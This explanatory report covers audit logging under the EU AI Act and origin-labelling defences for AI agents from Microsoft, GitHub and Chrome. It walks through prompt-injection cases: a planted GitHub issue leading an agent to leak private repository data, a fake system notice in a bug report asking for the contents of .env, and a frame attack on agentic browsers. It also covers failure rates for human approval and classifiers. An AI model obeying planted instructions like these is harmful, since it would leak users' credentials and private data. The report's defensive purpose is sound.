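The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after it goes on sale and while it is in use. An agent that screens job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but an assistant that summarises email probably wouldn't.

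The article leaves most of what the logs must contain open. It sets a detailed minimum only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention prompts, the origins of inputs or tamper evidence. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

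Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

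*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues against a narrow reading of Article 12. It argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. On that view, a log of the hijacked Project X run would also have to include what the user had delegated to the agent and whether anyone reviewed the message.

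### Privacy and storage

A complete record of the Project X run contains all twelve emails. Its joined reader list is unlikely to include an outside auditor, so the company would have to widen access or remove some of the text.

Blanking out a private sentence can conflict with tamper evidence, because the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. The missing sentence may also be the one an auditor needed to check. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting only the structure of a trace, meaning its items, links and order. An auditor could then detect deleted or rearranged entries without reading anyone's emails, but couldn't confirm what the emails contained.

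Traces can also expose passwords and access keys. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the same hidden folder as the credentials for the user's model provider and messaging accounts, so an investigator who copies the folder may get working keys to those accounts.

Storage costs depend largely on how often a system saves the same text. Some agent frameworks save a checkpoint after every step, and each checkpoint contains the entire conversation so far. Vispute and Kadam estimate that this takes about 560 KB for a stylised ten-step investigation, compared with 25 to 130 KB in their own format. Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If each step adds 10 KB, ten cumulative checkpoints take

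$$10 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 10) = 550 \text{ KB}$$

while saving each step once takes 100 KB. A system can therefore preserve the exact prompts fairly cheaply by storing each message once and recording which messages went into each prompt, in what order.

These are small amounts for one run, but an agent may complete hundreds of runs a day, so developers limit what they keep. By default, Vispute and Kadam's software keeps 50 investigations and deletes records after 14 days unless someone marks them to be saved. A deployer covered by Article 26 would have to change both settings to meet the six-month minimum.

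## What deployed labelling systems show

In 2026, Microsoft and GitHub built origin labels into software that developers can install. Much of it is experimental or off by default, so it offers more evidence about the work labelling requires than about how well it stops attacks. Microsoft's *Information-flow control: Moving toward secure, autonomous agents* describes the main design, which adapts FIDES to existing agents and tools.

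### Labels in a metadata field

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has no standard field for labelling how far data can be trusted or who may read it. Microsoft puts these labels in `_meta`, a general field that clients and servers can use to attach extra information to their messages. A server labels each result, and the agent's program combines that label with the conversation's label and attaches the combined label to the next tool call. Software that doesn't recognise the labels ignores them and works as before, without the protection.

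A label can apply to a whole message or to one part of it. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent calls a tool to post news of a product launch in a Teams channel. The call as a whole is labelled untrusted and public, but the text of the post is labelled trusted and readable by only two people.

GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents read and change repositories, labels its results if a developer switches the feature on. Each result gets a single label, so a search across several repositories is labelled private if any match comes from a private one. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, this is because the agent receives the search results as one block of text and could copy any part of it anywhere. Other software has to enforce the labels.

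GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, is one program that enforces labels. With an experimental flag on, it keeps a label for the conversation, updates it after every tool result, and checks calls to selected tools from GitHub's MCP server. These checks don't yet cover every tool or any other MCP server, so an agent could still leak data through a tool that has no rule.

### The GitHub issue attack

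Microsoft explains the design with a 2025 attack in which the security company Invariant Labs planted an issue in a public repository for a Pacman game. An agent working through the repository's issues read it, fetched data from the user's private repositories and put the data in a public pull request, even though all the tools worked as intended.

In Microsoft's version, an outsider opens an issue in a public repository asking for a comment with information from a private repository, `contoso/core`. An employee with access to both repositories has an agent handle the issue.

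| Step | Label on the new data | Conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Employee asks the agent to handle the issue | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Agent reads the issue | untrusted, public | untrusted, public |
| Agent reads a file in `contoso/core` | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| Agent tries to post a public comment | none | Blocked |

The policy allows both reads and blocks only the public post, because by then the conversation is both untrusted and private. This block never affects an agent that works only in public repositories or only in private ones, so the policy interferes with much less work than the plain integrity rule.

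It also stops fewer attacks. Planted text can still make the agent post a false comment under the employee's name while the conversation is untrusted and public, because no private data is involved.

### A leak without an attacker

In Microsoft's other example, an agent could leak data without an attacker being involved. Alex asks the agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. After reading both emails, the agent might send Marco the figures.

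Priya's email has the readers {Alex, Priya} and Marco's has {Alex, Marco}. The reply depends on both, so the program intersects the lists:

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

Marco isn't on the resulting list, so the agent can't send the reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the list would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

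The label would be the same if the reply said only that Alex will call tomorrow. A reply to Priya would need approval too, since she isn't allowed to read Marco's email. An agent that first read twenty emails from twenty people would need approval for nearly every reply. Handling each email in a separate conversation or keeping the emails in variables would avoid most of these approvals.

### One policy in plain words

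Microsoft wrote its policies in Rego, a programming language for access rules. The policy for posting to a Teams channel works as follows:

1. If the conversation is trusted, allow the post.
2. Otherwise, look up the channel's members. If all of them may read the text, allow the post.
3. If some of them may not, ask the user and list the people who would gain access.
4. If the program can't complete the check, refuse.

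For the product launch, the conversation is untrusted and two people are allowed to read the text. If the channel has a third member, the user has to decide.

Step 1 assumes, as Costa and colleagues do, that any disclosure from a trusted conversation is intentional, but the model can also disclose information by mistake. If a mail tool had this policy and coworkers' emails counted as trusted, the agent could send Marco the sales figures without asking. The mail policy would catch that leak only if it also checked the readers in trusted conversations or treated coworkers' emails as untrusted.

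Step 2, like any confidentiality rule, would still let a hijacked agent post a false announcement.

### The work of adding a tool

Most MCP servers don't send labels. Microsoft has released a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and these servers and adds the labels. For each tool, a developer has to describe the structure of its results, write a function that computes their labels, and write a policy or choose a ready-made one. A server with 30 tools needs 90 of these pieces, and somebody has to recheck them whenever the tools change.

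Microsoft also suggests a shortcut that uses the descriptions some servers already publish. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, or "open-world", meaning it interacts with outside parties. A policy could always allow read-only tools that stay inside a closed system, but allow those that reach outside, such as web search, only when all the arguments are public. It could require the user to review anything destructive. Results from open-world tools would count as untrusted, and those from tools that need a login as private.

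Such descriptions are weak evidence because a server can lie about its tools, and many servers publish no descriptions at all (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026). The standard assumes the worst case when a description is missing, so under this shortcut a harmless calendar tool without one might need the user's review every time.

The word "open-world" is also ambiguous. The maintainers point out that "external" could mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine. Someone who thinks of the company mailbox as a closed system might mark the mail tool as not open-world. In the Project X run, the outsider's email would then arrive without an untrusted label.

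### Hiding and quarantined models in a product

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026) announced a fuller version of FIDES. This version is an experimental part of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and so far works only in Python.

The announcement describes an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker files a report about a failed build and ends it with a fake system notice containing instructions to read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords and keys, and post its contents as a reply. The framework lets the agent read the file but labels the result private. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the reply. The framework would also have blocked an attempt to overwrite a file, because the file-writing tool doesn't accept calls from an untrusted conversation.

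By default, the framework also puts untrusted results in variables, so the main model doesn't automatically read the notice. To use the report, the agent can send the variable to a quarantined model, which the developer has to supply. Without one, the tool for this returns only placeholder text, according to Microsoft's documentation. The agent can also open the variable directly, but then the main model reads the notice and the conversation becomes untrusted.

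The settings include a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Before switching a policy on, a company can use this mode to find out how much ordinary work the policy would block. This would be a good source of data on false alarms, but neither of these Microsoft pages includes any.

### What happens to unlabelled data

If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework applies a default label. According to the May announcement, it treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public, the weakness that Narisetty and colleagues reported. Microsoft's documentation gives a safer default of untrusted and public, so the company has probably changed the default since then.

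However, the documentation also states that a tool without a label takes the combined label of its inputs. That suits a tool that reformats text. But if a developer forgets to label a tool that fetches web pages, and the agent calls it in a trusted conversation, this rule would label the page as trusted. The documentation doesn't specify which rule takes precedence.

Treating unlabelled results as public by default is also a problem. If someone adds a payroll tool and forgets to label it, the agent is allowed to post salaries anywhere. Treating unlabelled results as untrusted and private would be safe, but the agent could then do very little after calling any unlabelled tool.

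### Is a private repository trustworthy?

GitHub's server labels files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can add them. But a collaborator can copy in an outside library whose instructions contain a line an attacker planted, or save a customer's complaint as a test file. The label is correct about who added the text, but someone else may have written it. Release notes have the same problem. The server labels them as trusted even in public repositories, though they often list pull request titles, which outsiders can write.

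GitHub has a separate system, Agentic Workflows, which runs agents automatically on repositories and removes text below a chosen trust level before the agent sees it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* lists five levels, from highest to lowest: "merged", "approved", "unapproved", "none" and "blocked".

| Content | Label from GitHub's MCP server | Level in Agentic Workflows |
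|---|---|---|
| Merged code in a public repository | Untrusted | Merged |
| File on a private repository's main branch | Trusted | Merged |
| Issue in a private repository | Untrusted | Approved |
| Newcomer's issue in a public repository | Untrusted | Unapproved or none |

The two systems label merged public code differently because the server's label reflects who could have written the code, while Agentic Workflows treats a maintainer's review as grounds for trust. Under the server's rule, a maintainer's agent becomes untrusted as soon as it reads the project's own code. Agentic Workflows lets the agent work normally, but it also gives the highest trust to a planted comment that a reviewer missed. The systems also differ on private issues, and descriptions of the server conflict on this point. Microsoft's post describes private issues as trusted, while the server's documentation labels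 every issue untrusted. The stricter label seems right for a company that copies customers' reports into its private issues.

In Agentic Workflows, maintainers can correct a comment's level with a reaction. A thumbs-up raises the comment to "approved", and a thumbs-down, which takes precedence, hides it. Endorsing a comment this way takes little effort, but it works only if the maintainer reads closely enough to notice a planted line. If an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, everything the attacker writes from it is approved.

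Filtering is also hard to use for work that depends on input from strangers, such as sorting bug reports. GitHub Next suggests admitting "unapproved" content for this purpose. That keeps out accounts with no history but lets in first-time contributors, so an attacker may need only one small contribution. Agentic Workflows tracks where private data goes but doesn't yet block leaks between repositories. To limit them, it relies on other measures, including a network firewall and restrictions on what the agent can publish.

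GitHub's MCP server has a simpler filter called lockdown mode (GitHub, 2025). In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from collaborators who can change the code.

### No common standard yet

Labels are most useful if every server and client interprets them the same way. GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal, SEP-1913, to add trust and sensitivity markers to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A summary on the page for a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, lists markers on results, separate markers for items in a mixed result, and rules for keeping the markers across sessions.

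The proposal has not become part of the standard. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no trust labels among the changes in the July version, though that version adds a formal way to support optional extensions. The protocol's index of accepted proposals, with entries up to October, contains none on labels either. One of the protocol's interest groups is still discussing whether tool results should carry such labels at all, and it can only make recommendations.

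Until there is a standard, developers can put labels in `_meta`, as Microsoft does. The maintainers recommend this for testing an idea, but ordinary clients won't act on a field they don't recognise. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports the security company Akamai's warning that attackers could insert malicious entries in `_meta` to gain extra privileges. Microsoft's guarantee depends on attackers being unable to alter the labels, so a client has to know which server sent a label and whether anyone changed it on the way. The signed labels that Yocam and colleagues tested are one solution.

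### Limits on websites in Chrome

Google restricts Chrome's agent by origin without labelling each piece of data. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives each task one set of sites the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. If a user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site might be read-only and the grocery site writable. Instructions planted in a comment on the recipe page then can't make the agent act on the user's banking site.

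A gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides which sites are relevant to the task. The browser can then withhold everything else, including frames from unrelated sites. ROPE also keeps hostile text from the component that sets the limits.

Chrome's limits are coarser than labels. SOPGuard, the research defence for browsers, tracks data from each site, whereas Chrome's design lets the agent send anything it has read to any site it can write to. If a task involves both the user's webmail and a public forum, these limits alone won't stop the agent from posting a private email on the forum. Chrome is meant to ask for confirmation before the agent sends messages or pays for something.

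The first version tracked only the writable sites. This may help explain a finding by Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, who tested seven browsers in January and February. They built a page that showed another site in a frame, with instructions for the agent to include the frame's text in a summary and type the summary into a form that submitted itself. The attack stole the text in ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for the attack, so the separation between sites there depended on the model resisting the injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection but less capable agents.

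### Do approval dialogs work?

Many of these systems ask a person when the rules don't settle a case. Microsoft argues that these dialogs can work better if they show where untrusted data came from, or who would gain access to private data. That is plausible, but the post cites no test of it. The sample Teams policy shows one difficulty, since its message lists the user IDs of the people who would gain access, and each ID is a string of 32 letters and digits. Alex would probably need to see a name, such as "Marco", to make a good decision.

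The best figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and don't involve origin labels. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which Anthropic measured how often people and an automated classifier stopped dangerous commands. People stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used its safety data to support its product decision to replace most manual approvals with the classifier, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

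The decline supports Kolluri and colleagues' argument that labels are useful because they reduce the number of questions. But people missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so asking less often wouldn't by itself make approval a strong defence. A company would do better to block an action that should never happen, such as posting a password file publicly, than to ask for approval.

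Microsoft and GitHub Next don't report how many real attacks their labels have blocked, how many legitimate calls they have stopped, or how users responded. Some of these numbers could come from existing records, since Agentic Workflows logs every item it filters and Agent Framework logs blocked calls and calls sent for approval. A researcher could test whether showing the origin helps by giving all participants the same mix of safe and hostile requests and showing the origin to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The researcher would then compare how many attacks each group stops and how many legitimate requests each group refuses.
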